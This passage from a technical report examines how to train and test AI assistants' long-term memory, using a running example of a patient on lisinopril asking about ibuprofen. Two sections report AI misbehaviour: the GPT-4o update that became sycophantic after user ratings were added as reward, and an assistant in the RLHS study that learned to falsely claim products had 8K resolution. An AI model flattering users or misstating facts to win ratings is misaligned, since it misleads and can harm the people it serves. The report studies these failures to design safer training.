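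To make the comparison fairer, Yan, Bahloul and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-R2*, pick some sessions at random and restore the memory that one attempt had just before each of them. The model then redoes that session several times from the same starting point. For redo $j$ of session $t$, which leaves the memory $M_{t,j}$, the reward is

$$r_{t,j} = \text{QA}(M_{t,j}, Q_t) - \lambda\,\text{Comp}(M_{t,j}, t) $$

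$Q_t$ is the set of questions whose evidence lies in session $t$, QA is the average score on them, and Comp penalises a memory that grows beyond a set share of the conversation. GRPO then computes the advantages among these redos alone. The model also learns from complete attempts, in which each session's questions must be answered from the final memory at the end of the history, so unlike MemBuilder, this method checks whether a note survives.

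Yan and colleagues trained on only two LoCoMo conversations and compared several versions of their method. They scored answers by their word overlap with the correct answer.

| Training method | Score | Needed evidence missing from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 49.7 | 6.7% |
| Ordinary GRPO, without the redone sessions | 46.6 | 10.2% |
| Full method, but no gradual lengthening | 24.1 | 46.5% |

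The fairer comparison helped a little, but training on gradually longer histories (up to 8 sessions, then 16, then 32) helped far more. When the model started with 32 sessions, its validation score peaked at 47 and then fell to 27, because early mistakes damaged the memory that every later session used. A developer training an assistant for a year of care should probably start with histories spanning a few weeks.

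Assigning credit to the session that holds the evidence would cause trouble in medicine. If the model deletes lisinopril from its memory in session 20, training penalizes session 1, where the evidence is. It penalizes session 20 only if a question also draws on something said there. *Uni-Mem* (2026), which also assigns credit to the events that hold the evidence, identifies the same gap for later updates and deletions and proposes an attribution rule meant to cover them.

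The other problem is scoring by word overlap. If the right answer is "lisinopril 20 mg" and the model answers "lisinopril 10 mg", two of the three words match, so the wrong dose earns two thirds of the marks.

### Deleting a note to see whether it mattered

Jia and colleagues assign credit by removing notes and asking again. Their system logs which notes each search returned and which ones the model cited in its answer. It then deletes a cited note and has the model answer a second time. The credit for note $i$ on one question is

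$$u_i = \text{correct}\cdot(0.3\,\text{retrieved}_i + 0.3\,\text{cited}_i + 0.4\,\text{flips}_i) - \text{wrong}\cdot\text{cited}_i\cdot\text{cures}_i$$

Every term is 1 or 0. "Flips" means that deleting the note turns a right answer into a wrong one, and "cures" means that deleting it turns a wrong answer into a right one. If deleting the lisinopril note makes the warning about ibuprofen disappear, the note earns 1.0. If the warning remains, perhaps because another note also lists the drug, the lisinopril note earns 0.6. A note with an old dose that misled the model earns −1.

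Ordinary questions work poorly for this test because several notes often support the same answer. Jia and colleagues therefore generated questions that depend on a single message. Removing that message made the answer wrong 98.7% of the time, compared with 5.2% for LoCoMo's own questions.

The deletion test still covers only about 15% of memory operations. For many of the others, including decisions to store nothing, a critic, which is a small second model trained on earlier logs, estimates how useful the decision was.

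Jia and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-weight model with three kinds of reward, adding more detailed credit each time:

| Reward | LoCoMo | LongMemEval |
|---|---|---|
| Final score only | 63.4% | 66.0% |
| Adding the critic and records of retrieval and citation | 70.2% | 72.5% |
| Adding the deletion test | 77.5% | 79.0% |

This is the best evidence so far that precise credit improves a trained memory. The last step, which changes only the deletion test, adds about seven points on both sets of conversations. The LoCoMo result comes from five held-out conversations, but the LongMemEval test used 400.

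It provides less evidence about forgetting, because the system keeps every message word for word and never deletes anything outside these tests. Jia and colleagues also point out that LoCoMo contains no facts that are later overturned. The model's note categories were also suited to one kind of conversation. After training on LoCoMo, the model scored only 58.4% on LongMemEval, but new categories raised that to 71.2% without further training. A diabetes clinic would probably need its own categories.

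A note can also seem worthless only because nobody has needed it yet. About 75% of the notes never appeared in any search result, and deleting all of them changed accuracy by only 0.1 points. By that measure, a note about an allergy would seem just as worthless if nobody had asked about it yet.

Tang, Liu and Sarabi (2026), in *Learning What to Remember*, compare whole memories instead of deleting single notes. If $F_{t,j}$ is the expected score on question $j$ with the memory as it stands after rewrite $t$, the credit for that rewrite is

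$$\text{MG}_t = \sum_{j=t}^{N} (F_{t,j} - F_{t-1,j})$$

Suppose the rewrite in session 20 drops lisinopril, and the chance of a right answer about ibuprofen in session 40 falls from 90% to 10%. Session 20 then loses 0.8 for that question, which puts the penalty on the rewrite that caused the problem. This method takes a lot of extra computing because the model has to answer every later question using the memory from each of the 40 sessions. If each session has one question, a single attempt takes more than 800 answers.

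Tang and colleagues tried this on scientific papers and privacy policies, but not on dialogue. On the scientific papers, training raised the score for identifying relations between items from 15.5 to 26.5 and cut the average memory from 202 tokens to 43. The model learned to discard whatever it didn't need to answer the later questions, which is safe only if those questions cover everything that matters.

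They also prove that subtracting the old memory's score changes only how noisy each estimate is, not the expected direction of learning. Better credit assignment of this kind therefore gets the model to the same goal with fewer attempts, but it can't fix a badly chosen goal.

### Why a higher average can be less safe

Nearly all of this work aims for high average accuracy, or something close to it. Suppose a test has 100 questions, one of which is about a patient's penicillin allergy. Policy A misses only three ordinary questions, such as the name of the patient's dog, while policy B misses only the allergy question. A scores 97 and B scores 99, but most patients would prefer A.

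If the allergy question has weight $w$ and every other question has weight 1, the scores become

$$\text{A} = \frac{96 + w}{99 + w}, \qquad \text{B} = \frac{99}{99 + w}$$

so A wins only if $w > 3$, that is, if the allergy question weighs more than three ordinary ones. With a weight of 10, A scores 97.2% and B 90.8%.

GRPO makes the unweighted version worse. If A and B are the only two attempts in a group, the mean is 98 and the standard deviation is 1, so A's advantage is −1 and B's is +1. Training would then push the model away from remembering the allergy just as strongly as if B had led by 40 points.

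Giving a question extra weight has no effect if it is never asked. In MemBuilder, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the questions, five at a time, and may not have asked about a casual remark on penicillin. A developer would have to add such facts to the training histories, ask about them many sessions later, and give those questions extra weight.

A clinical system offers direct evidence that averages can hide rare dangers. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) describes a memory that deletes old notes when a score passes a threshold. One method set the threshold by limiting the loss of "never-forget" facts, averaged over every kind of note. Because such facts are rare, the average looked acceptable even though the system lost 8.1% of them. A stricter rule reduced the loss to 0.3%, but it deleted only 16% of the notes that were safe to delete, compared with 76% under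 the first method.

### Has anyone weighted errors by harm?

No published method for training a model to write its own memory appears to weight errors by the harm they could do. Several use weights for other purposes. MemBuilder strengthens learning fourfold for whichever type of searchable memory the questions draw on most often, which does little for a fact that is needed only once a year. Jia and colleagues' scale measures whether a note changed an answer, regardless of the stakes.

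*LazyMem* (2026) trains a model to select evidence from retrieved messages. It gives keeping evidence a weight of 0.915 so that keeping evidence counts for more than discarding noise. The paper describes this weight as a preference for recall, not a calibrated estimate of the harm errors cause.

A reward can also be based directly on the quality of each edit. *TRUSTMEM* (Yang, Paul and colleagues, 2026) has a second model check every update for lost information, damage to existing notes and unsupported additions. This reduced omissions by 40%, corruption by 79% and invented content by 50%, each compared with the best earlier method for that kind of error. Such a check could catch the deletion of lisinopril in session 20 without waiting for session 40. However, the reward has no scale of severity, so nothing ensures that deleting a record of an allergy is penalized more than deleting the name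 of a restaurant.

*Retention Consequence in Lifecycle Memory Control* (2026) proposes labeling each stored item with what could happen if it were forgotten, separately from how well supported it is. A report of an allergy could then be marked as low confidence and still be the last item the system deletes.

The closest thing to harm weighting comes from training a model to use a memory rather than write one. *PReMind* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gave a model pictures of household scenes, some of them dangerous, along with stored facts about the people in them. The model chooses whether to consult the memory. It gains $\rho$ for a correct choice, loses $\lambda_u \rho$ for an unnecessary lookup, and loses $\lambda_m \rho$ for skipping a necessary one, with $\lambda_m > \lambda_u$. A separate part of the reward penalises advice that would be dangerous in the scene. Training raised the share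 of answers that handled both the hazard and the personal fact correctly from 12.9% to 28.6%. But the penalty for skipping a necessary lookup is the same whether the memory holds a severe allergy or a favourite snack.

After Oh and colleagues' first round of training, the model recommended staying still in 20.5% of answers about emergencies where that was not the right advice, up from 1.8% before training, so they had to add a penalty for stock phrases. Weighting allergy questions heavily could similarly produce a model that brings up penicillin whenever anyone mentions a cold.

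Graded penalties already exist outside memory training. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) uses a reward that subtracts 3.0 for a clinically contraindicated response and 2.0 for an invented fact. Both belong to a group of flags in which only the most serious failure counts. Three invented facts therefore reduce the reward by 2.0 in total, less than a single contraindicated response does, so small errors can't add up to outweigh a dangerous one. The drawback is that once a conversation contains the worst failure, further failures in that group add no penalty.

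A similar scale for memory edits seems technically possible. Wang and colleagues already sort safety-critical test questions into categories such as missed contraindications and incorrect medication recommendations. Clinicians could attach a penalty to each category, though the right penalty also depends on the patient. For example, forgetting a diuretic matters much more for someone who takes lisinopril and has a sore knee.

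## Rewarding results that appear months later

Clinicians can decide how heavily to penalise a kidney injury, but the penalty can be applied during training only after someone has learned of the injury and traced it to the advice. In the running example, that takes three more sessions, whereas the patient's opinion of the answer is available within a minute.

Suppose the patient wants ibuprofen for knee pain because it worked last time. The patient gives the assistant five stars if it agrees, but three if it recommends paracetamol and talking to the pharmacist, because the patient wanted agreement and the knee still hurts.

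### Ratings for each session, or health over a year

The two goals look like this side by side:

$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t\right] \qquad \text{or} \qquad \max_\pi \mathbb{E}[Y] \;\text{ subject to }\; \Pr(\text{serious harm}) \le \varepsilon$$

Here $u_t$ is the patient's rating of session $t$, $Y$ is a measure of health at the end of the year, and $\varepsilon$ is the highest acceptable chance of serious harm. In most sessions, a clear and correct answer does well on both goals, but they conflict when the patient wants something risky.

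The limit on harm can rule out actions that would still raise the model's total reward after a penalty. If approving ibuprofen adds 2 points to the rating and causes one serious injury per 1,000 approvals, a penalty of 1,000 points per injury subtracts only 1 point per approval on average. Approving still gains the model 1 point, so it keeps approving. For this reason, Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, warns against expressing firm clinical exclusions only as large negative rewards. Even a limit on average risk may not be enough for rare, severe harms. Zhao suggests that these may need rules that block specific actions, and clinicians with the authority to overrule the system.

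An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 showed the conflict in a real product. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been holding flattery in check. The new model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. A small trial had looked good because users liked the model. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after finishing the release. It also found that stored memories made the flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that they do so broadly.

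In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That would help with advice people come to regret, but less with declining kidney function, which can go on for months without symptoms while the patient stays satisfied.

### What each signal leaves out

Other immediate reactions have the same weakness as ratings. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared AI that sought a relationship with the user to AI that avoided one. The relationship-seeking version made people feel about 2.5 percentage points more positive in the moment, but the gain shrank over repeated sessions and long-term psychosocial health did not improve.

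Corrections are more informative. If a patient has to repeat that they can't swallow large tablets, the assistant has lost a fact it needed, and this is clear without waiting a year. Repeated requests are harder to interpret. A patient who asks for ibuprofen a fourth time may have already received the right answer three times. Giving in would also stop the requests, so rewarding the assistant for fewer of them would encourage the accommodation that causes drift.

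Developers could instead reward adherence, which is whether the patient follows the advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) ran a trial in which 2,302 people in the UK had a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Two to three weeks later, 76% of those who had discussed health, careers or relationships reported following its advice, but their well-being was no better than that of a control group who had talked about hobbies. Giving the model personal details raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. People in that group also reported higher well-being than those who got unpersonalised advice, so adherence and benefit can rise together. But a reward for adherence would also count it as a success when a patient follows harmful advice, such as taking the ibuprofen.

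Laboratory results are more objective, but many things besides the advice affect them. Some also worsen at first. Starting an ACE inhibitor often lowers eGFR slightly, even though the drug can protect the kidneys over several years, so a reward based on next month's eGFR would penalize a good treatment. A low HbA1c can come from good blood sugar control or from frequent, dangerous episodes of low blood sugar.

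A clinician can spot the ibuprofen error the day it happens, so clinician review is the best early signal for known dangers. But it is expensive, and the reviewer needs the full history.

### How a useful warning can look harmful

Suppose 1,000 patients on lisinopril and a diuretic ask about ibuprofen. The assistant warns most of those with weak kidneys and approves ibuprofen for most of the others. The warning halves the risk of kidney injury in both groups.

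| Kidneys | Answer | Patients | Injured within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Warning | 160 | 16 (10%) |
| Weak | Approval | 40 | 8 (20%) |
| Healthy | Warning | 200 | 2 (1%) |
| Healthy | Approval | 600 | 12 (2%) |

None of the 38 injuries has happened yet on the day of the conversation, so if approval gets better ratings, a model trained that week learns to approve.

Waiting a year brings a different problem, which statisticians call confounding. By then, 18 of the 360 patients who got a warning have had an injury (5.0%), compared with 20 of the 640 who got approval (3.1%). The warnings appear to cause harm because they went mostly to people already at risk, which is also why stopping metformin appeared harmful in the earlier example.

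Missing tests distort the result further. Suppose five in six warned patients later have a blood test, because the warning sent them to a doctor, but only half of the others do. The recorded injuries are then 15 after a warning and 10 after approval, or rates of 4.2% and 1.6%. Even among patients with weak kidneys, the recorded rates are 8.3% after a warning and 10% after approval, so a warning that halves the risk appears to reduce it by only a sixth.

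Statisticians can correct for this by dividing each count by the chance that a patient had a test, which recovers the true 18 and 20. *Estimating individualized treatment rules in longitudinal studies with covariate-driven observation times* uses two weights of this kind, one to correct for who gets which treatment and one for when doctors take measurements, and applies them to UK records to study the choice between two antidepressants. The method works only if the records include the reasons some patients get tested and others don't.

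### Training memory on users' corrections

A developer can avoid waiting months for a result by rewarding something that users reveal in every session. *MULTISESSIONCOLLAB* (Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues, 2026) uses their corrections. In this benchmark, a language model plays a user who needs help with a problem and has three preferences about how to receive it, such as short answers with the key points at the end. The user keeps a draft solution and updates it only when the assistant's help is useful and respects those preferences. If the assistant ignores a preference, the user corrects it by restating the preference.

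After each session, the assistant writes a reflection $r$ on what it has learned about the user and updates its memory. If $C$ is the set of messages in which the user enforced a preference, the reward is

$$R(r, C) = R_{\text{coverage}}(r, C) + R_{\text{format}}(r)$$

A judge model scores how fully the reflection covers those messages without inventing anything, and GRPO reinforces the reflections that score higher than others about the same conversation. The test used 100 simulated users, each with 20 sessions on each of five problem sets.

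| Model and measure | No memory | Memory | Memory after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, problems solved | 36.2% | 35.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, corrections per session | 2.67 | 2.62 | 2.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, problems solved | 34.0% | 35.5% | 36.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, corrections per session | 2.63 | 2.11 | 1.85 |

Training reduced corrections more clearly than it improved solutions. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the Llama model solved 41.0% after training and 41.9% with untrained memory, a difference well within chance. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, needed more corrections on MedQA with memory than without it (3.76 against 3.26). Mehri and colleagues also tested memory with 19 people, who took on assigned preferences. By the third coding session, the median conversation took 6 turns with memory and 10 without.

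None of this measures safety. MedQA measures whether the user ends up with the right exam answer, and no fact from an earlier session makes that answer dangerous. The simulated preferences concern style and never change. In the knee-pain case, a demand to stop mentioning kidneys would count as a correction, and a reflection that recorded it faithfully would earn the most reward. Recording it is reasonable, but the AI still has to warn the user about ibuprofen later.

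Simulated users also don't always object to the same things as real ones. *TellOnce* (2026) compared simulated corrections of coding assistants with 357 real ones from five AI researchers. The simulator recovered the exact preference behind a correction about two thirds of the time.

### Learning when people want their memories used

Corrections don't show whether the user would have preferred an answer written without any memory. To test this for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), researchers at Cambridge, Stanford and other universities had 87 people each compare two answers from the same model, one written with nine retrieved memories and one with none. The study used the participants' own ChatGPT queries and memory profiles.

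When the prompt told the model to use memories where appropriate, people preferred the answer written with memory 38.7% of the time and the one written without it 41.9% of the time. When the prompt pushed the model to personalise, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. The researchers had picked queries for which memory changed the answer substantially, so these figures don't describe everyday use.

Automatic judges chose answers with memory much more often than people did. Among the 291 pairs with a strong preference, people chose the answer with memory 45% of the time, GPT-5.2 chose it 67% of the time, and an existing reward model chose it 81% of the time. Training an assistant on either judge would therefore push it to personalise more than users want.

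The researchers then fitted their own reward model to people's choices:

$$P(\text{prefers the answer with memory}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x})}}$$

The vector $\mathbf{x}$ holds 12 features of the comparison, such as how relevant the memories are and whether an answer assumes too much about the user. The weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$ are fitted to the data. The model correctly predicted 72.8% of choices by people who were not in its training data, compared with 58.1% for GPT-5.2. That is close to the limit of possible accuracy, because when participants repeated comparisons in which they had a strong preference three days later, they picked the same side only 74% of the time.

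However, headings and length have the two largest weights. An increase of one standard deviation in headings multiplies the odds of a preference by 1.9, while the same increase in the relevance of the memories multiplies them by 1.5. An assistant trained on this reward might first learn to add headings. The researchers have not yet used the reward for training.

This study doesn't measure safety either, because participants chose the answer they would rather receive. A patient may prefer the answer written without memory because it leaves out the kidney warning. Participants also had instructions to keep sensitive information out of their profiles, which probably excluded many of the diagnoses and drugs that matter most in medicine.

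### Giving feedback after seeing the consequences

People might judge advice better if they knew how it turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, let a model simulate the outcome before anyone gives feedback. They distinguish two estimates of how useful an answer will be:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}[U(s)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim w}[U(s)]$$

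$U(s)$ is the benefit to the user if the true situation is $s$. In the foresight estimate, $b$ is what the evaluator believes after reading the answer, so a model can raise its score by making the evaluator too optimistic. In the hindsight estimate, $w$ comes from a simulator that does not see the answer. The simulator may be wrong, but the model gains nothing by describing the situation as better than it is.

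Their main test was a simulated shop with three products, whose features only the assistant could see. A simulated customer who wanted, for example, an 8K television asked questions and chose a product or none. The simulator then revealed whether the chosen product had what the customer wanted, and another call to a language model judged which of two interactions was better. When trained on immediate feedback, the assistant learned to claim 8K resolution for televisions that didn't have it. Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with the trained assistants.

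| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

Ratings given right after the conversation did not distinguish between the two assistants, which is strong evidence against relying on immediate ratings. However, the participants were following an assigned shopping brief and lost no money of their own.

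Medicine is harder because the consequence is rare, whereas a customer who buys a television always finds out whether it has 8K resolution. If taking all three drugs for a year harms one patient in 158, as in the study that bpac nz cites, a system that simulates one future per answer will show a comfortable knee and healthy kidneys more than 99% of the time. Hindsight feedback would then favour ibuprofen too. A developer could simulate hundreds of futures for each answer, or show the evaluator the risk as a number, but both methods depend on a risk estimate that remains very uncertain.

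Nobody appears to have published a direct successor that simulates months of consequences. *ReLiveGym* (2026) instead gives agents real outcomes by replaying weeks of recorded events. After each simulated day, the agent receives a note of its past commitments, what happened, and counts such as its false alarms. Replay suits predictions about events the agent can't influence, but it can't show how a patient's kidney function would have changed after different advice.

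Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper at ICML, argue that AI companies should offer an optional mode trained for long-term well-being. They propose asking users follow-up questions days or weeks later, and using the answers for training once researchers have validated them. They also suggest a value model, $V(h)$, which predicts the eventual outcome from the history so far. Each session can then earn the change in that prediction:

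$$r_t = V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t)$$

If approving ibuprofen lowers the predicted chance of a good year from 95% to 93%, session 9 immediately receives a reward of −0.02. When the year ends, the true outcome $Y$ replaces the last prediction, and the rewards add up to $Y - V(h_1)$. The assistant can't affect $V(h_1)$, so a poor value model slows learning without changing the goal. It can change the goal if the developer never collects $Y$ and trains on predictions alone.

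### Treatment rules that depend on the patient's history

Statisticians have worked on delayed results in medicine for over twenty years. A dynamic treatment regime is a set of rules, one for each decision, that map a patient's history to the next treatment. *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* credits Murphy and Robins with the idea of finding the best such rules. In this report's notation, a regime is a policy $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$ whose actions are treatments.

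One standard method, Q-learning, starts from the last decision and works backwards, as *Who will benefit from antidepressants in the acute treatment of bipolar depression?* explains for a trial with two stages. With two decisions, it estimates

$$Q_2(h_2, a_2) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid h_2, a_2], \qquad Q_1(h_1, a_1) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a_2} Q_2(h_2, a_2) \,\middle|\, h_1, a_1\right]$$

Suppose the first decision is which painkiller to use in session 9, and the second is whether to stop metformin after the kidney result in session 12. Patients with a low result have an 80% chance of a good year if they stop metformin and 60% if they continue. The method values a low result at 80%, then finds the painkiller with the best overall prospects. It scores the early choice assuming that later choices will be good, so a later mistake with metformin doesn't count against the ibuprofen.

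*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists three assumptions required to learn such rules from records. Consistency means that patients who received a treatment show what that treatment does. Positivity means that patients with a given history sometimes received each treatment the policy might choose. Sequential ignorability means that the recorded history includes every factor that influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome. The survey shows that, under these assumptions, the statisticians' calculation is the same as the backward calculation in reinforcement learning.

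Someone also has to choose $Y$. Zhao points out that a reward for short hospital stays can encourage doctors to discharge patients too early. In *medR*, Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) call reward design the fundamental bottleneck in this field and use language models to draft and check rewards. A reward drafted this way still contains a judgment about how much kidney risk to accept for a given amount of pain relief.

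### Judging a policy that no doctor followed

Before using a new policy, a developer would want to estimate its results from old records. One method, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy recommends:

$$\hat{V}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t})}{\mu(a_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t})} \right) Y_i$$

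Here $\mu$ is the probability that doctors chose that action. Suppose the policy always picks one action, and at each of 12 monthly decisions doctors picked the same one 80% of the time. Then doctors' choices matched the policy all year for only $0.8^{12}$, or about 7%, of patients. Out of a thousand records, about 69 would be usable, each counted roughly 15 times. If doctors agreed half the time, only one record in 4,096 would be usable. Where no doctor ever took the recommended action, the records contain no direct evidence about it.

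Developers can fill such gaps with a model of how patients respond, but then the estimate depends on that model. Zhao adds that several methods can produce similar estimates and still share a false assumption. The problem is worse for a conversational assistant, because its action is a paragraph of text that no doctor has written word for word. Researchers would have to group answers into broad actions, such as "warns about the combination", and lose any difference in how clearly the answers gave the warning.

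*MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark whose simulated patients respond to treatment, unlike those in AMIE's and HealthJev's tests, so a new policy can be tested on them directly. The simulator draws on intensive-care records of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It scores effectiveness by organ function and safety separately by blood lactate, so a good average can't hide a dangerous period. But these patients don't hold conversations, and doctors measure and treat them far more closely than patients at home.

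Randomisation can remove the confounding because chance decides who gets which message. In a micro-randomised trial, an app makes that random choice many times for the same person. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) used data from such a trial with 28 people to build a simulator for an exercise policy. For three measures of engagement, such as wearing a fitness tracker, an average of 97.7% of the real observations fell within the simulator's 95% ranges. The simulator can therefore imitate the trial's participants, but a new policy may lead to situations the trial never recorded.

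Zhao considers this kind of experiment suitable for low-risk messages. An assistant could randomise the day it reminds patients to have a blood test, but it couldn't ethically withhold the ibuprofen warning from half of them.

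## Testing behaviour over many sessions

Most tests of assistants over many sessions use simulated patients or prewritten conversations, so that bad advice can't harm anyone. Few tests follow real people for more than a few weeks. The table lists the main designs, from least to most realistic.

| Design | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a fixed history | Whether the assistant finds and uses facts in a transcript | How its own advice would have changed the transcript |
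| The same question at several memory sizes | Whether a fuller memory makes the answer worse | How often users would ask such a question |
| Questions while memory accumulates | Whether early errors in the notes damage later answers | How a user would react to those answers |
| A simulated user who reacts | Whether the user and the assistant push each other off course | Whether real people would react the same way |
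| Actors over several visits | Whether the assistant copes with people | Effects on anyone's health |
| A randomized trial lasting weeks | Whether the assistant changes people's lives | Rare or slow harms |
| Follow-up in real use | Rare and slow harms among actual users | Whether the assistant caused them |

### What a fixed history leaves out

In the first three designs, the user's side of the conversation is usually scripted, and often the assistant's side is too. When the assistant's side is scripted, the model being tested has to continue from advice it didn't give. For example, a model that would have recommended ibuprofen in session 9 may be given a record that already includes a warning against it.

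Let $\mu$ be the policy that produced the history and $\pi$ the assistant under test. A fixed history measures the first quantity below, but a user experiences the second:

$$\mathbb{E}_{h_t \sim \mu}\left[\text{fail}(\pi, h_t)\right] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}_{h_t \sim \pi}\left[\text{fail}(\pi, h_t)\right]$$

An assistant's failure rate on test transcripts can differ greatly from its failure rate in use. Suppose an assistant wrongly loosens a correct HbA1c target in 5% of sessions and, once the record holds a loosened target, restores the right one in only 10% of sessions. A test on transcripts with the correct target would show a 5% failure rate. In use, the share of sessions with a wrong target settles at 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.10), or one third. A test can also overstate the failure rate if the transcript contains worse advice than the assistant would have given.

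### LongMemEval, the source of many fixed histories

*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced 500 questions that many later studies reuse, including several of the training experiments described earlier. The questions test five abilities: recalling a detail, combining information from several sessions, reasoning about dates, noticing that a fact has changed, and declining to answer when the user never gave the information.

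The user mentions the necessary facts only in passing. For example, the user brings up a new car while asking for help with car insurance. A program then inserts these conversations among unrelated ones, making a history of about 115,000 tokens in the short version and 500 sessions in the long one.

Patients mention new tablets in much the same way, but the rest of the test's history is less like a medical record. It comes from public chat collections and simulated conversations that don't conflict with the planted facts, so it contains few near-duplicates. *Beyond Recall* (2026) puts the published scores of memory systems at 68% to 85% and notes that every answer is stated in the history. The scores therefore don't measure whether a system can answer a question like the one about ibuprofen, where the right answer isn't stated anywhere in the patient's history.

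The choice of test also affects which system looks best. *EvalMem* (2026) compared seven memory systems, and the one that led on two sets of conversations scored lower than another on LongMemEval. All seven scored an average of 7.3 points lower on a set that emphasises changing facts than on LoCoMo.

### The same question with a fuller memory

The contamination study kept its questions fixed while the memory grew, and the same design can measure forgetting. *MemTrace* (2026) tested memory systems on the same questions with fresh and then saturated memory. On questions about current facts, MIRIX and A-Mem scored almost the same with fresh memory, at 56.4% and 55.3%. With saturated memory, MIRIX fell to 26.4% and A-Mem to 42.0%, a difference that would not have shown up in tests on fresh memory alone.

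*The Price of Scale in Proactive Memory Recall* (2026) tested filters for detecting whether any stored message is relevant enough to bring up. A simple similarity filter found the right message 71% of the time among 8 stored messages, but 8% of the time among 2,048. Storing the right message three times made no difference at the larger size. The best filter at that size found the right message only 37% of the time.

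*MemConflict* (2026) found that every memory system it tested did worse when 20 to 25 sessions separated an old fact from its replacement than when 5 to 10 did.

### A test for the knee-pain question

A good test of the running example needs two simulated patients whose histories differ only in session 7.

| Session | Danger version | Control version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks about breakfast and mentions starting lisinopril | Same |
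| 4 | Mentions that the doctor has added a diuretic | Same |
| 6 | Says that their father's doctor has stopped the father's lisinopril | Same |
| 7 | Says that the doctor has raised the lisinopril dose | Says that the doctor has stopped both drugs because blood pressure is down |
| 9 | Asks whether ibuprofen is all right for knee pain | Same |

The sessions in between are ordinary conversations about sleep, blood pressure and the sore knee. In session 9, the user asks the question without naming any other drug or asking the assistant to look back at earlier sessions.

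The developer should set the pass criteria before testing. In the danger version, the answer passes if it advises against ibuprofen, gives the lisinopril or the diuretic as the reason, and suggests a safer first step, such as paracetamol. In the control version, it passes if it doesn't treat either drug as current, though it may still give the usual cautions about painkillers. The assistant has to pass both versions, because one that forgets the drugs fails the danger version and one that warns everybody about drugs they once took fails the control.

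Two further runs help to explain the result. The no-memory baseline is needed because a careful model might tell anyone on blood pressure tablets to avoid ibuprofen, and some of that general caution could be mistaken for memory. The other run puts both drugs in the message itself, to check that the model knows about the interaction. For example, a model might pass the danger version 90% of the time with the drugs in the message, 60% with its memory and 5% with neither. Memory would then have raised the pass rate by 55 percentage points, and faulty memory would account for the 30-point gap between 60% and 90%.

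The clinicians grading the answers should see the patient's history, but not which system or run produced each answer. The developer should also restore the memory after every question, so that one answer can't serve as a hint for the next, and repeat the test with more filler and a longer gap before session 7. A real test would need many patients with different drugs, since a model may identify this interaction but miss others.

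The history in this test is still fixed. To make it depend on the model's answers, the test could have the simulated patient take ibuprofen whenever the model says they can, and base the kidney result in session 12 on whether they took it.

### Acting on what an agent remembers

*MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 701 multi-session tasks, which average about seven sessions each. An agent can't complete the later sessions without information from the earlier ones. For example, after buying a television, it has to choose a stand that fits. The memory comes from the agent's own searches and purchases, so an early mistake can carry over into later sessions.

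Agents that score almost perfectly on LoCoMo did badly in this study. In the shopping tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the right item 79% of the time but got all six purchases right in only 12% of tasks. If the purchases were independent, it would have got all six right about 24% of the time. The lower figure fits the study's finding that success fell as tasks went on. He et al. suggest that small errors in the agent's picture of the situation build up across sessions.

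Low scores on the hardest tasks in the benchmark reflect planning ability at least as much as memory. In these tasks, an agent had to fill 30 slots in a group trip while respecting what earlier travellers had chosen. Every system failed every task, including agents that could see the complete history. Results also depend heavily on the model. With GPT-5-mini as the agent and keyword search as its memory, the plans satisfied 45% of the constraints. When *Harness the Memory* (2026) repeated these tasks with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, no memory system got above 4.0%, including the same keyword search.

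### A ranking that reverses within nine weeks

Most memory tests start with conversations and work out the right answers afterwards, which allows mistakes. An audit cited in *Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) found errors in 6.4% of the answers in one such test, LoCoMo. Spencer's method starts with the facts instead. A program writes a script of facts about a fictional user, including when each fact starts and stops being true. A language model turns the script into chats and emails, and a check confirms that they contain every fact. The questions and answers come directly from the script.

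In the longer of two tests, six fictional users each had nine weeks of history. At each of three points, every memory system used Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer 108 questions three times. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Memory design | Week 3 | Week 6 | Week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited summary with a size limit | 81.2% | 79.6% | 78.4% |
| Embedding search | 75.3% | 68.8% | 74.7% |
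| Graph that records who said what | 75.9% | 79.0% | 90.4% |
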